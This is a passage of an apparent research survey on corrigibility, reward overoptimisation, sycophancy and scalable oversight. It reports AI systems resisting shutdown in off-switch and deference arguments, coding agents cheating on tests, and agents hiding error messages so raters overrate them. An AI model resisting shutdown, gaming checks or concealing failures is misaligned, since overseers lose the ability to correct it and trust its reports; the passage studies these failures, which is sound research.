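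Other recent work supports the link between uncertainty and deference. In *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game*, Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025) replace the abstract belief with one that a robot learns from a person's choices, such as comparisons between risottos with different amounts of butter. They allow for people who can't reliably tell similar options apart, and find that the robot leaves its off switch alone only if it is uncertain about what the person wants, though uncertainty isn't always sufficient. *The Oversight Game* (2025) cites a result by Garber and colleagues that a machine with the right goal may still resist shutdown if it has information that the person lacks.

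### Orders that make no sense to the robot

In *Should Robots be Obedient?*, Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2017) studied how particular errors affect obedience. In their setup, a person gives a robot an order at every step. The robot uses her orders to infer what she values, then does what it thinks is best for her, even if she ordered something else. If she sometimes makes mistakes and the robot's model of her is right, it does better than a robot that obeys every order. As it learns, it becomes less obedient, until it follows her orders only when they are correct.

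The researchers then gave the robot the wrong list of features. When the list left out relevant features, the robot obeyed less than it should have and could do worse than a blindly obedient robot. When the list included irrelevant ones, it obeyed more than it would have with the correct list and still learned to serve her as well as possible.

A small example shows why the two errors differ. Alice can choose between hotels costing £50, £100 and £150. She wants the middle one because it is quiet, and orders a robot to book it. A robot that knows only the prices, and values each pound equally, can explain a choice of the cheapest or the most expensive hotel. Whatever weight it gives to price, the middle hotel is never the best, so it treats her order as a mistake and books something else. A robot that also knows the noise level, the floor and the colour of the lobby can find some goal that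 explains the order, and it learns from further orders that the lobby doesn't matter. A longer list of features, like a modest human model, is safer because it rules out less of what a person might do.

Milli and colleagues also tested errors in β, the robot's assumption about how reliably the person chooses. A robot that acts on the single best-fitting goal behaves the same way whatever β it assumes, because a wrong β only rescales that goal. A fully Bayesian robot is optimal in theory but more fragile to this error. Its β determines how quickly the person's orders outweigh its prior, so a wrong value can change what it does.

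*Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) shows that a machine in an assistance game, also called CIRL, can be uncertain and still have no reason to accept correction. In Carey's example, the machine is uncertain whether a parameter θ is 0 or 1. A safe action is worth 1, and a risky one is worth 2 − 52θ, which is either 2 or −50. Because of a programmer's sign error, the machine calculates the risky action's value as 2 + 52θ, which is either 2 or 54. The risky action therefore looks better than the safe one for both values of θ. The person's orders can still give the machine information about θ, but they can't change its decision, and it will also ignore an instruction to shut down.

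Carey supposes that the sign error occurs 10 per cent of the time and that θ is 1 half the time. The loss of 50 then happens in 5 per cent of games and lowers the average payoff by 2.5, more than the most anyone can win. Programming the machine to obey every shutdown command solves the problem unless the machine can avoid the situations in which the button works, in which case it does avoid them. A wrong prior can have the same effect as the sign error, because the theorems about deference assume that the machine's beliefs are correct.

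Carey recommends building a machine that has a small, separately verified shutdown module and no incentive to remove it. The module should work even if the rest of the system is badly wrong. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) also moves away from relying on uncertainty about what people want. It proves that a small fixed set of goals can guarantee deference in a version of the off-switch game where each player sees only part of the situation. Those goals still have to be specified correctly, but they are far simpler than everything a person values.

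### The argument from fully updated deference

In the off-switch game, the robot can learn what the person wants only by letting her decide. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledged that a robot with other sources of information might disable the switch, learn what it needs and then choose for itself. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), has turned this possibility into a general objection, which Arbital's *Problem of fully updated deference* sets out.

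Suppose a machine has narrowed the person's goal down to two equally likely candidates when it sees her reach for the off switch. With illustrative numbers, a compromise between the two goals would achieve 40 per cent of what is possible under either. People know which goal is right, so if the machine shuts down, they will achieve 60 per cent without it. Shutting down is better than compromising. But the machine may also be able to avoid shutdown, study people until it knows which goal is right, and then achieve 95 per cent. If it expects to learn which goal is right, it has a reason to resist shutdown.

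Making the uncertainty impossible to resolve doesn't help, because a machine that can't learn any more will maximise the average of the remaining goals. Designers can't make people's behaviour uninformative either, because the argument for deferring relies on people acting on the right goal, and a machine can learn from watching them.

The machine's resistance may serve people well if it will eventually learn what they really want, but it is dangerous if the machine settles on something else. Astral Codex Ten's *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) includes an exchange between Russell and Yudkowsky on this point. Russell replied that the machine could become certain of a terrible goal only if its designers had given every better goal a probability of zero. He said that if the prior left out the true goal but included one that was 0.1 per cent different, people would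 still get at least 99.9 per cent of the possible benefit. He also argued that continuing to observe is an action, so the machine would ask permission unless it was sure that observing was harmless.

Yudkowsky answered that the machine will act on its own once it expects further evidence not to be worth collecting, even if it is still uncertain. He also thinks any rule people can now write down for learning human values would settle on something far from those values. According to Astral Codex Ten, the central question is whether the machine can end up with a wrong model that nobody can correct.

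The tea example shows that this can happen even without the kind of prior Russell describes. The assistant initially gave the true goal a probability of one half and still ended up almost certain of a false one, because its model of the human was wrong. A broad prior over goals does not protect a learner from a narrow assumption about how goals produce behaviour. *The Specification Trap* (2025) makes the related point that, in assistance games, being unsure which utility function a person has is different from being unsure whether she has one.

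Russell's 99.9 per cent is harder to assess. It assumes that the hypothesis the learner settles on has nearly the right goal, but the evidence favours hypotheses that predict accurately. Skalse and Abate's theorems show that small errors in a human model can lead to large errors in the inferred reward, but not that they usually do. Yudkowsky's claim that every available rule would end far from human values is also unproven. The argument does establish that uncertainty is only a temporary safeguard, which lasts while the machine can still learn something from people that it can't learn another way.

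### How a learner could notice that its model is wrong

A learner could watch for signs that none of its hypotheses fits. Bobu and colleagues proposed in 2020 that a robot should estimate how rational a person appears while it infers her goal. If no goal on its list explains her behaviour, its estimate of her rationality, β, falls and it learns less from that behaviour. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* similarly notes that a robot would typically lose confidence and choose not to act if it saw actions that were very unlikely under every hypothesis.

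But a low β can mean either that the person is choosing carelessly or that the robot is missing something she cares about. In the off-switch game, a robot has less reason to defer to a person it thinks is irrational, but it should defer more if it suspects its own model is wrong. A low β is therefore a useful warning only if designers decide in advance to treat a poor fit as evidence against the model. The warning also fails when the person's behaviour is regular for a reason the robot doesn't know about. If the tea were nearer every morning, the office worker would take it every time, and the estimate of β would rise.

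Milli and colleagues designed a more specific test for missing features. A robot that acts on the best-fitting goal should obey almost any order when that order is its only evidence. They had the robot obey the first ten orders regardless and check, for each one, whether a goal fitted to that order alone would have led it to obey. If the check often failed, as it would with the £100 hotel, the robot kept obeying. In simulations, it did better than a robot without the check when features were missing, and just as well when they weren't.

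Carey found a case in which a wrong model passes a test of predictive accuracy. A person always orders the better of two actions, but the machine can't tell them apart and has recorded both as the same action, so it predicts her orders without error. When it starts acting for itself, it always performs the worse one. If the better action is shutting down, the machine can ignore every instruction to shut down while its predictions remain perfectly accurate.

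Designers can also test a model on choices they kept out of training. This check exposed the error in the case of the tea drinker's 280 cups, but only because the assistant had to predict tea either 50 or 80 per cent of the time. If it could adjust the strength of her preference, it would settle on one that predicts tea 70 per cent of the time. That would perfectly match any number of new mornings, even though the model would still be wrong about what she wants.

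*Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) shows how to construct such a fit. If the reward for each action is the logarithm of the probability that the person takes it, the exponential formula returns exactly those probabilities. For the tea drinker, the rewards would be log 0.7 and log 0.3. Skalse and Abate pointed out that such a reward exists for anyone who has some chance of taking every action, so we can't infer their reasons from a good fit. A model can also match the average choices of a mixed population without describing any of its members. Milli and Dragan showed that a model that predicts people's actions better can be worse at inferring their goals.

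An overall score can also hide a poor fit among the best options. In *When Softmax Fails at the Top*, Erol, Evren and colleagues (2026) examined the exponential formula in a different field, training networks to recognise two views of the same image. Similarity scores in that task have a maximum, and the formula's usual assumption about noise fitted poorly near it. The researchers tested the formula by comparing it with a family of alternatives with one extra parameter. The same approach could test a model of a person, but only for errors that the designer has thought of.

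Designers have to change the situation to catch a wrong model that fits well. If someone swaps the cups, a model based on a preference for tea predicts that the woman will keep taking mostly tea, but she starts taking mostly coffee. To try this test, somebody has to suspect that the position of the cups matters.

Using several models of a person can suggest which changes to try. One model might assume that she chooses by taste and another that she takes the nearest cup. They predict the same choice on ordinary mornings but different choices after the cups are swapped, so an assistant could ask her before acting in that situation. Agreement between models is weaker evidence than it looks, because they may share a mistake. In Steinhardt and Evans's smoking example, none of the standard models would separate the smoker's addiction from his values, so they could all agree that he wants cigarettes.

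Another option is to slow down learning. Peter Grünwald and Thijs van Ommen showed in 2017 that ordinary Bayesian updating can perform badly when the model is wrong, even in simple regression problems. They proposed making each observation count for less by raising its probability to a power below 1, chosen according to how well the learner predicts new data. With a power of 0.1, the 400 mornings would count as 40, and the odds that the woman prefers tea would be about 9 to 1 instead of 2.5 billion to 1. A machine that learned this way would stay open to correction for longer. But with a fixed power it would still move towards the same wrong hypothesis, reaching odds of 2.5 billion to 1 after 4,000 mornings.

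### Whether human correction repairs the error

A learner that is already certain changes its mind slowly. In the tea example, each coffee is 2.5 times as likely if the woman is indifferent as it is if she prefers tea. After the first 400 mornings, she would have to take coffee 24 times in a row to bring the odds back to even.

Even a learner that responds quickly to evidence may draw the wrong conclusion. Suppose Alice cancels three bookings because the hotels are noisy, and all three are in the old town. If her assistant can represent noise, further cancellations will lead it to the real reason. If it can represent districts but not noise, it will learn to avoid the old town. The next hotels it books elsewhere happen to be quiet, so she stops correcting it. It now also passes over quiet hotels in the old town, but Alice doesn't hear about them, so she can't correct the mistake.

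A falling number of corrections can therefore mean either that the model has improved or that Alice doesn't see its remaining mistakes. Designers could distinguish the two by showing her a random sample of the hotels the assistant rejected, as well as the ones it booked. They could also look for a feature that her cancellations share but the model can't represent. If they find one, they can add it to the model, which would make a repair that more cancellations alone could not.

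Alice's corrections can still limit the harm without repairing the model, as long as she sees each booking in time to cancel it. That protection is weakest if the assistant decides whether to ask her, because the false certainty that causes a bad booking also makes asking seem unnecessary. A fixed rule that Alice must approve every expensive booking would still apply when the assistant was wrongly sure of what she wanted.

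## What happens when a stronger optimiser is given the same flawed reward?

An assistant with a slightly wrong reward may still behave well if training pushes it only gently towards high scores. Developers can increase that push, called optimisation pressure, without collecting new data. They can train for longer, loosen the KL limit or pick the best of 1,000 answers instead of the best of four. The reward's errors stay the same, but they affect behaviour more.

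A useful test case is sycophancy, in which a chatbot endorses what a user says or implies even when that conflicts with the facts or sound judgment. Shapira and colleagues measure it as the probability that a chatbot agrees with a false belief the user has expressed, averaged over many prompts. They worked out when training against a fixed reward model raises that probability.

### When optimisation makes a trait more common

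Under a KL limit, the best policy weights each of the base policy's responses by exp(score / τ). If we call 1/τ the pressure, this weight is exp(pressure × score). Shapira and colleagues prove that, for any trait a response can have,

change in the trait's frequency = Cov(trait, weight) / average weight,

with the covariance and the average both calculated over the base policy's responses. The covariance is positive when responses with the trait tend to have larger weights. So a trait becomes more common exactly when it goes together with high weights, whether or not raters meant to reward it.

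For a trait that is either present or absent, the theorem becomes a rule about odds:

new odds = old odds × (average weight with the trait / average weight without it).

Suppose 20 per cent of a base policy's answers agree with a user's mistake, and each scores 1 point more than an answer that corrects the mistake. The table shows how common agreement becomes from that starting rate and from a starting rate of 0.1 per cent.

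| Pressure | Starting at 20% | Starting at 0.1% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | 0.3% |
| 3 | 83% | 2% |
| 7 | 99.6% | 52% |

Shapira and colleagues conclude that amplification effectively disappears when the base policy is confident in its own knowledge. A more capable model could become less sycophantic in this way, since a model confident in the right answer rarely agrees with a wrong one to begin with. In the table, however, confidence only delays the problem. A model that starts out agreeing 0.1 per cent of the time instead of 20 per cent needs about 5.5 more units of pressure to reach the same rate of agreement.

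Under weak pressure, the weight is roughly 1 + pressure × score, so the change is roughly pressure × Cov(trait, score). Only average scores matter then, so agreement spreads if agreeing answers score higher on average. At a pressure of 0.1, the 20 per cent in the example rises to about 21.6 per cent.

Best-of-N sampling has its own version of the theorem:

change in the trait's frequency = N × Cov(trait, U^(N−1)),

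where U is the share of the base policy's responses that score no higher than the one in question. Here only the ranking matters. Every agreeing answer in the example outscores every correcting one, so the user gets a correction only if all N answers are corrections. With a 20 per cent starting share, the best of four answers agrees 59 per cent of the time, and the best of 16 agrees 97 per cent of the time.

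### Do real reward models favour agreement?

To find out, Shapira and colleagues took factual questions and added a user's mistaken view, such as "I think the answer is Yes, but I'm really not sure". In other prompts, the user challenged the chatbot's first answer. A language model wrote 128 answers to each prompt, 64 when told to support the user and 64 when told to stick to the facts. Public reward models scored all of them.

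Agreeing answers had the higher average score on roughly 30 to 40 per cent of prompts. The figure was similar for three reward models with about 0.4, 3 and 7 billion parameters.

The researchers then sorted the prompts by whether agreement or correction scored higher, and applied best-of-N to a different model's ordinary answers. With the same reward model, increasing N made the chatbot more sycophantic and less truthful on prompts where agreement scored higher, but had the opposite effect where correction scored higher. A developer who looked only at the average could therefore miss the harm.

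The instructions may have changed the style of the answers as well as their content, and a reward model might prefer an encouraging tone, for example. The researchers did not control for sentiment or length, so the figure of 30 to 40 per cent is uncertain. The test of direction is less affected, because the scores correctly predicted what happened to answers written without those instructions.

Raters might favour agreement because it seems supportive, or because they share the user's mistake. Shapira and colleagues conjecture that this bias is stronger when the person who writes a prompt also rates the answers. Developers could check this by comparing prompt writers' ratings with other people's ratings of the same answers.

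The researchers also derive the smallest correction that stops training from increasing agreement. It subtracts a penalty from the score of any answer that endorses a false belief:

penalty = log(average weight of agreeing answers / average weight of correcting answers) / pressure,

or zero if that is negative. In the example, the penalty is exactly the 1 point by which agreeing answers were ahead. But the method needs a reliable detector of agreement, and a policy under pressure may learn to exploit the detector's mistakes. They did not train a model with this penalty, though they cite experiments by Papadatos and Freedman in which a similar one reduced sycophancy under best-of-N.

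### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT, on 25 April 2025 and began withdrawing it three days later. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and encouraged impulsive actions.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gives an early assessment of the cause. The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial alone, including an extra reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that together these changes weakened its main reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check".

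A small change in how two rewards are weighted can reverse the direction of training. Suppose the main reward scores answers that correct the user 1 point higher than answers that agree, while users' ratings score agreeing answers 3 points higher. If the ratings have a weight of 20 per cent, the combined reward favours correction by 0.2 points. At 30 per cent, it favours agreement by 0.2 points, and further optimisation makes the chatbot more sycophantic.

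OpenAI had tested the update on a small group of users before releasing it, and they seemed to like it. But the test relied on thumbs-up ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage patterns. These measure much the same kind of approval as the new reward, so the test could hardly reveal that approval was the problem. OpenAI's other evaluations generally looked good too, but none of those it required before a release tracked sycophancy. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, and OpenAI released it anyway. It has since promised to block releases over such concerns even when the numbers look good.

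OpenAI changed several things at once, including how the model used its memory of past conversations, so we can't tell from this episode how much the ratings contributed. In *Sycophancy in GPT-4o*, Willison quotes an earlier company statement that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback". A thumbs-up for one reply records how the user feels at that moment, and may be a poor measure of whether the advice turns out well.

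### A reward that is right 99.8 per cent of the time

Rare high-scoring answers can change which behaviour training favours as optimisation pressure grows. Shapira and colleagues construct a case in which agreeing answers always score 1, while correcting answers usually score 0 but occasionally score much higher. Training then favours agreement under weak pressure but correction under strong pressure.

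The reverse case is more worrying. Suppose 80 per cent of a base policy's answers are corrections, worth 1, and the other 20 per cent are agreeing answers, worth 0. The reward model scores every answer correctly, except that it gives a 3 to the 1 in 100 agreeing answers that are unusually charming. It therefore scores 99.8 per cent of the base policy's output correctly.

| Pressure | Answers that agree with the mistake | Average learned score | Average true value |
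|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 0.81 | 0.80 |
| 1 | 10% | 0.95 | 0.90 |
| 2 | 15% | 1.20 | 0.85 |
| 3 | 51% | 1.99 | 0.49 |
| 4 | 88% | 2.76 | 0.12 |

At first, training makes the chatbot more truthful, and a developer who stopped at a pressure of 1 would call the reward model a success. By a pressure of 4, the chatbot is far worse than it was before training, even though its score from the reward model has risen throughout. Researchers call this overoptimisation. A low error on the training data doesn't guarantee good behaviour, because that error is averaged over what the base policy does, and a stronger optimiser shifts the policy towards outputs that the reward model scores wrongly.

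Comparing average scores would not have given a warning, because corrections score much higher on average. The penalty above would also have been zero at a pressure of 1, but would need to be about 0.85 at a pressure of 4. A better way to spot the problem before training is to sample many answers and have people check the highest-scoring ones. The highest-scoring of 16 answers would be a charming one only 3 per cent of the time, compared with 86 per cent for the highest-scoring of 1,000. This works only if people can recognise a bad answer.

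### How far developers can push

Language models show the same rise and fall. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) replaced human raters with a large reward model because human labels were too expensive. They used its labels on 100,000 comparisons to train smaller reward models, which had 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then optimised policies against the smaller models and treated the large model's score as the true reward.

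With *d* as the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, the results fitted two curves:

best-of-N: true score = d × (a − b × d)

reinforcement learning: true score = d × (a − b × log d)

The number *a* sets how quickly the true score rises at first, and *b* sets how quickly errors overtake the gains. For best-of-N, the true score peaks at d = a / (2b) and falls back to its starting level at twice that distance, where the KL divergence is four times its value at the peak. Gao and colleagues chose this curve using values of N up to 1,000, and it correctly predicted the results up to 60,000.

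If the errors were independent, normally distributed noise, the true score would never fall. Optimisation would partly select answers whose errors raised their scores, but it would also still find better answers. Gao and colleagues attribute the fall mainly to policies producing answers unlike those the reward model was trained on. For instance, longer answers may be better throughout the training data, so the reward model learns to give longer answers higher scores, and it continues to do so even at lengths where adding more no longer helps.

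Larger reward models had a smaller *b*, so policies could be pushed further before the true score fell. More data also helped. A KL penalty did not raise the true score at any given distance. It only had the same effect as stopping training early, although the researchers warn that this may depend on their settings. They also calculate that repeatedly collecting fresh labels and retraining the reward model should add b × d × log(number of rounds) to the final true score. They did not test this, but it fits what Christiano and colleagues saw in Pong, where new comparisons throughout training prevented a failure.

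The benefit of extra data grows slowly. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, find that the best achievable gain is roughly proportional to

√min(log M, K),

where M is the number of comparisons and K is the KL divergence that developers allow. Once K exceeds log M, further pressure brings no more improvement and risks exploiting the reward model's errors. Ten times as many comparisons justify only about 2.3 more nats of divergence. The researchers tested the dependence on data with a reward model of 70 billion parameters in place of people and up to 300,000 comparisons, and the formula fitted well for three sizes of smaller reward model.

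In the studies by Gao and colleagues and by Aouad and colleagues, the stand-in for people labelled answers according to its own scores, which also counted as the truth. More data can therefore correct the errors they measured, but not a shared human preference for agreement, because Shapira and colleagues derive that bias even for a reward model with unlimited data. A developer who collects ten times as many labels and optimises correspondingly harder may get better answers in general but more sycophancy where raters are biased towards agreement.

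A larger reward model isn't reliably safer either. *HARVE* (2026) tested eight open reward models on pairs of a good response and one written to exploit common weaknesses. The models' average rates of preferring the good response ranged from 68 to 84 per cent, and the largest model, with 20 billion parameters, did worse than several smaller ones on most kinds of exploit. Over-optimisation also occurs without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that Gao and colleagues' curve for reinforcement learning also fits methods like DPO, which don't use one.

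### Errors that a KL limit does not contain

A KL limit is supposed to keep a policy close to behaviour that the reward model can score accurately. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) shows that whether this works depends on how common the reward model's extreme errors are. Errors are light-tailed if extreme values become rare at least exponentially fast, as in a normal distribution, and heavy-tailed if they become rare more slowly.

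Suppose the reward overrates a base policy's response by more than *t* with probability 1/t². The chance that it overrates a response by more than a million is then one in a trillion. A policy that produces such a response once in every 1,000 gains at least 1,000 in average reward without being any more useful. Its KL divergence from the base policy is only about 0.02 nats, compared with about 0.19 for picking the better of two answers. If the errors were normally distributed, the same gain would require more KL divergence than any realistic limit would allow.

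Kwa and colleagues also prove that if errors are light-tailed and unrelated to true value, and true value has no upper limit, weakening the KL penalty can raise true value as high as you like. They tested two open reward models and found scores consistent with light tails. In a deliberate search for high-scoring text, the top result was so improbable that using it in 1 per cent of responses would add 13 nats of KL divergence, while raising the average reward by less than 0.03.

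But sycophancy breaks the second condition, because the error is largest when the answer is false. Kwa and colleagues think errors in practice are probably not independent of true value. They conclude that KL penalties alone can't explain why RLHF has worked so far, and note that a bounded reward would rule out the extreme case.

Longer tasks create another gap. Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, call a learned or designed reward a proxy if it correlates with the true reward over the situations a base policy visits. They say that reward hacking has occurred if a policy optimised for the proxy ends up worse than the base policy by the true reward. They prove that

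true gain ≥ (1/r) × (proxy gain − √((1 − r²) × χ²)),

with both gains in standard deviations. Here *r* is the correlation, and χ² measures how far the optimised policy has moved from the situations and actions of the base policy. With a correlation of 0.9 and a χ² of 1, a proxy gain above 0.44 guarantees a real improvement. If χ² is 100, the proxy gain has to be above 4.4.

The usual KL penalty in RLHF compares the choices the trained policy and the reference policy make in each situation, but not the situations they reach. In a simulation of diabetes treatment, the proxy reward counted the cost of insulin, so the policy gave slightly less insulin at each step. Each choice looked normal, but the patient's glucose drifted far outside the healthy range. Laidlaw and colleagues compared penalties on choices with penalties on the situations visited. In their results, higher numbers are better,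 and the traffic and glucose figures are in thousands.

| Task | Base policy | Proxy, no penalty | KL penalty on choices | Best penalty on situations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.33 | −1.15 |
| Pandemic response | −12.26 | −29.57 | −12.20 | −10.24 |
| Glucose | −72.6 | −599.0 | −73.4 | −47.6 |
| Chatbot | 16.37 | 9.16 | 16.81 | 16.94 |

For a chatbot that writes a single reply, the two kinds of penalty are equivalent, which may be why the usual one has worked well there. Laidlaw and colleagues expect the choice between them to matter more as developers train language models on long conversations and tasks that use tools. The last figure comes from using χ² in place of KL, which penalises large departures much less heavily. In the example of the charming answers, raising the pressure from 1 to 4 increases the KL divergence from 0.07 to 5.1 nats, but χ² from 0.19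 to 387.

### Sudden failures in more capable agents

Stronger optimisation can also come from a more capable agent. In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) trained agents of different sizes on nine deliberately flawed rewards, in simulations of traffic, a pandemic, diabetes treatment and a video game. They also varied training time, the precision of the agents' actions and the quality of their observations.

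In one traffic simulation, the true goal was to shorten journeys, but the agent's reward was the average speed of all cars. Smaller networks merged their cars onto the motorway, which slowed the traffic a little. Networks above a certain size stopped their cars on the slip road for good. This raised the average speed because the many cars on the motorway went faster, but the people waiting to join never arrived.

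Under five of the nine flawed rewards, more capable agents scored worse on the true reward, and in four of those cases the drop was sudden. Developers who extrapolated from the smaller agents would have had no warning. The true and flawed rewards were strongly correlated in most cases, so checking the correlation wouldn't have helped either. Pan and colleagues suggest comparing each new agent's behaviour with a trusted agent's to detect a change of strategy.

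Greater capability did no harm in some of the tests. In the video game, the pilot's reward was for surviving while shooting as little as possible, although the true goal was to score points. More capable agents flew better, survived longer and earned more points by passing checkpoints.

Gao and colleagues also found no extra harm from a larger policy. Models with 1.2 and 6 billion parameters reached their best true score at almost the same KL divergence and exploited the reward model about equally. Those models wrote single replies, and both could presumably write the kinds of text that the reward model overrated. In the traffic simulation, the larger networks found a strategy that the smaller ones missed. A stronger policy is probably most dangerous when the flaw takes skill to exploit. But Gao and colleagues compared only two sizes, and they warn that their curves may not hold for models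 that can deliberately manipulate a reward model.

### Do newer models exploit their rewards more?

Most recent evidence on reward hacking comes from agents that write software, where automated tests judge the work instead of people. *Maintaining Benchmarks Against Increasingly Capable Agents* (2026) measured how often the models it compared had cheated on tasks they all appeared to pass. Violations generally became more common with each release until GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1. On 49 tasks from SWE-Bench Pro, Anthropic's Opus 4.7 broke the rules on 24 per cent and its later Fable 5 on 73 per cent. These rates depend on how many loopholes each task left open, so they are not a fixed property of the models.

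*SpecBench* (2026) found the opposite trend on long programming tasks. It measured the gap between an agent's scores on visible tests and on hidden tests of the same software. Stronger models had smaller gaps, though never zero. The two results are compatible because a weaker model can have a large gap without cheating, simply by writing brittle code that handles only the visible cases. That problem shrinks as models become more skilled, but their ability to find loopholes in the test system grows.

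Comparing two models from the same family shows the effect of training more clearly. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026) tested DeepSeek-V3 and R1-Zero, a version of it with additional reinforcement learning. According to *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), DeepSeek-V3 exploited flaws in 0.6 per cent of cases and R1-Zero in 13.9 per cent. This suggests that optimisation matters as well as general ability, but *EvalSafetyGap* warns against inferring a general effect of scale from such comparisons.

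The link between sycophancy and capability is just as unsettled. Perez and colleagues found in 2022 that larger language models more often repeated a user's preferred answer. *Diagnosing and Mitigating Sycophancy and Skepticism in LLM Causal Judgment* (2026) gave models wrong hints on 100 hard mathematics problems. GPT-5.1 followed the hint on 8 and the much older GPT-3.5 on none, apparently because GPT-3.5 couldn't construct a plausible argument for the hinted answer. On easier problems, GPT-3.5 followed the hint 24 to 32 per cent of the time. In *Agentic Scaffolding Amplifies Sycophantic Behavior in Large Language Models* (2026), OpenAI's reasoning model o3 gave up correct answers under pressure 18 per cent of the time, compared with 13 per cent for GPT-4.1.

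Some sycophancy appears before any reward model is involved. Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026), in *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, tested 13 versions of open models at successive stages of training. Every base model shifted towards an answer that someone suggested in the prompt, and shifted further if that person was a professor than if they were unreliable. Giving up an answer when a user objects was largely absent from base models but present in every later version, including those whose only further training was imitating example conversations. Optimisation can amplify this existing sycophancy, as the covariance theorem describes, but even training with a perfect reward model would start from a model that already had some.

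Yao and colleagues also show why counting how often a model changes its answer can mislead. A model changes its answer only if the user's claim outweighs its initial confidence, and post-training makes models more confident. A newer model may therefore change its answers less often while giving the user's opinion just as much weight. To compare that weight across models, developers have to use questions on which the models' initial confidence was equal.

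## What happens when tasks outgrow what people can judge?

The raters in the previous section sometimes preferred the wrong answer, but they could read the answers they were rating. Learning from ratings assumes that the rater sees what matters, which is nearly true for short answers. Someone who asks a chatbot for a synonym can read the whole reply and judge it at once, but if they ask an agent to spend a week rebuilding a company's billing software, they will probably see only a summary, a few of the files and whether the program starts.

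The assumption can fail even for short clips. Lang and Forré (2025), in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, recall a 2017 experiment in which evaluators watched videos of a simulated robot hand that was supposed to grasp a ball. Sometimes the hand was only in front of the ball, but the evaluators thought it was holding the ball and rated it well. No choice of β or link function would correct this, because the evaluators were rating a grasp that hadn't happened.

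Longer tasks make this worse, partly because their consequences often appear after the rating. For example, a traveller may rate a booking assistant when the chat ends but not find out until the airport whether the ticket exists.

Raters also never see much of the work, and the share they check shrinks as jobs get longer. In ten minutes, a rater can read about the same number of log lines whether the job took an hour or a week.

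Even a reviewer who sees everything is more likely to miss a mistake when the job is longer. If an agent makes a mistake on 1 per cent of its steps and the reviewer catches nine out of ten mistakes, however long the job is, the chance that she misses at least one is about 1 per cent for 10 steps, 10 per cent for 100 steps and 63 per cent for 1,000 steps.

Raters' random errors partly cancel out over a long task, but a consistent bias accumulates. Suppose a careful policy is better than a showy one by 0.05 per step, and raters overrate the showy one by 0.1 per step. The showy policy then looks better by 0.05 per step. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, raters who add up their impressions will prefer it 62 per cent of the time after 10 steps and 99 per cent of the time after 100.

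### A worse policy with a cleaner record

The effect of unseen work is easiest to isolate by comparing two policies that each do 100 jobs. Policy A fails at 20 of them, and all 20 failures are visible. Policy B fails at 30, but only 5 of those failures are visible.

| Out of 100 jobs | Policy A | Policy B |
|---|---|---|
| Succeed | 80 | 70 |
| Fail visibly | 20 | 5 |
| Fail out of sight | 0 | 25 |
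| Look successful | 80 | 95 |

A rater who trusts appearances will prefer B. If she compares a random job from each policy, there is a 19 per cent chance that A's job visibly fails while B's looks fine, and a 4 per cent chance of the reverse. B therefore wins 83 per cent of the comparisons in which she can see a difference. Further comparisons would only raise the probability the learner assigns to B being better.

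Being equally suspicious of A and B doesn't help. If she assumes that a third of all the jobs that look fine have failed, A's score drops from 80 to 53 and B's from 95 to 63, so B is still ahead. She would have to be suspicious of B in particular. If she knew that 25 of B's 95 clean-looking jobs had failed, she would lower B's score to its true value of 70.

Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024) describe the general case in *When Your AIs Deceive You*. If a rater knows exactly how a policy behaves and reasons perfectly about it, her feedback is right on average, however little she sees. But a rater who knew that much about A and B would already know which was better.

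### Hiding failures and paying to impress

Lang and Foote's team model a rater who uses what she can see to form a belief about what happened. She then chooses between two jobs by the Boltzmann formula, based on how good she expects each one to be. The learner applies the ordinary formula, as if she had seen everything. Even with unlimited comparisons, it learns how good the work looks to her instead of how good it is. For any policy,

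apparent value = true value + average overestimate − average underestimate.

Suppose training finds the policy with the highest apparent value, but it isn't the truly best one. It has more apparent value than the best policy but less true value, so raters must overestimate it more or underestimate it less. Lang and colleagues call a larger overestimate deceptive inflation and a smaller underestimate overjustification. They prove that at least one must occur whenever each policy is suboptimal by the other's standard and the same events always look the same to the rater.

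Policy B is a case of deceptive inflation. In one of the paper's examples, an agent installs software for graphics cards and can choose to suppress error messages. If the log doesn't mention part of the installation, the user can't tell whether the agent skipped it or tried, failed and hid the error. A user who rarely suspects a hidden error will rate the agent higher if it hides its errors.

Overjustification is less obvious, because the agent gives the rater accurate information. Lang and colleagues compare it to a doctoral student with a weekly one-hour supervisor meeting. Fifteen minutes would be enough to report last week's work, but the student spends the whole hour proving how much they did, and the two of them never discuss what to do next. In the software example, a successful installation normally produces no message. If the user thinks silence means the agent did nothing, the agent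 learns to print a long log the user would rather not have.

Training therefore encourages hiding when raters are trusting and showing off when they are suspicious. Either can happen without any intention to deceive. The theorem assumes little more than the equation above, so its conclusion is hard to avoid, but it doesn't establish how large the loss will be, which depends on the task and on what raters believe.

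### Evaluators who got worse at judging

Experiments with real people suggest that the loss can be large. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) trained models with 7 billion parameters to write short Python programs and to answer two-choice questions about a passage of around 5,000 tokens, arguing for the answer they chose.

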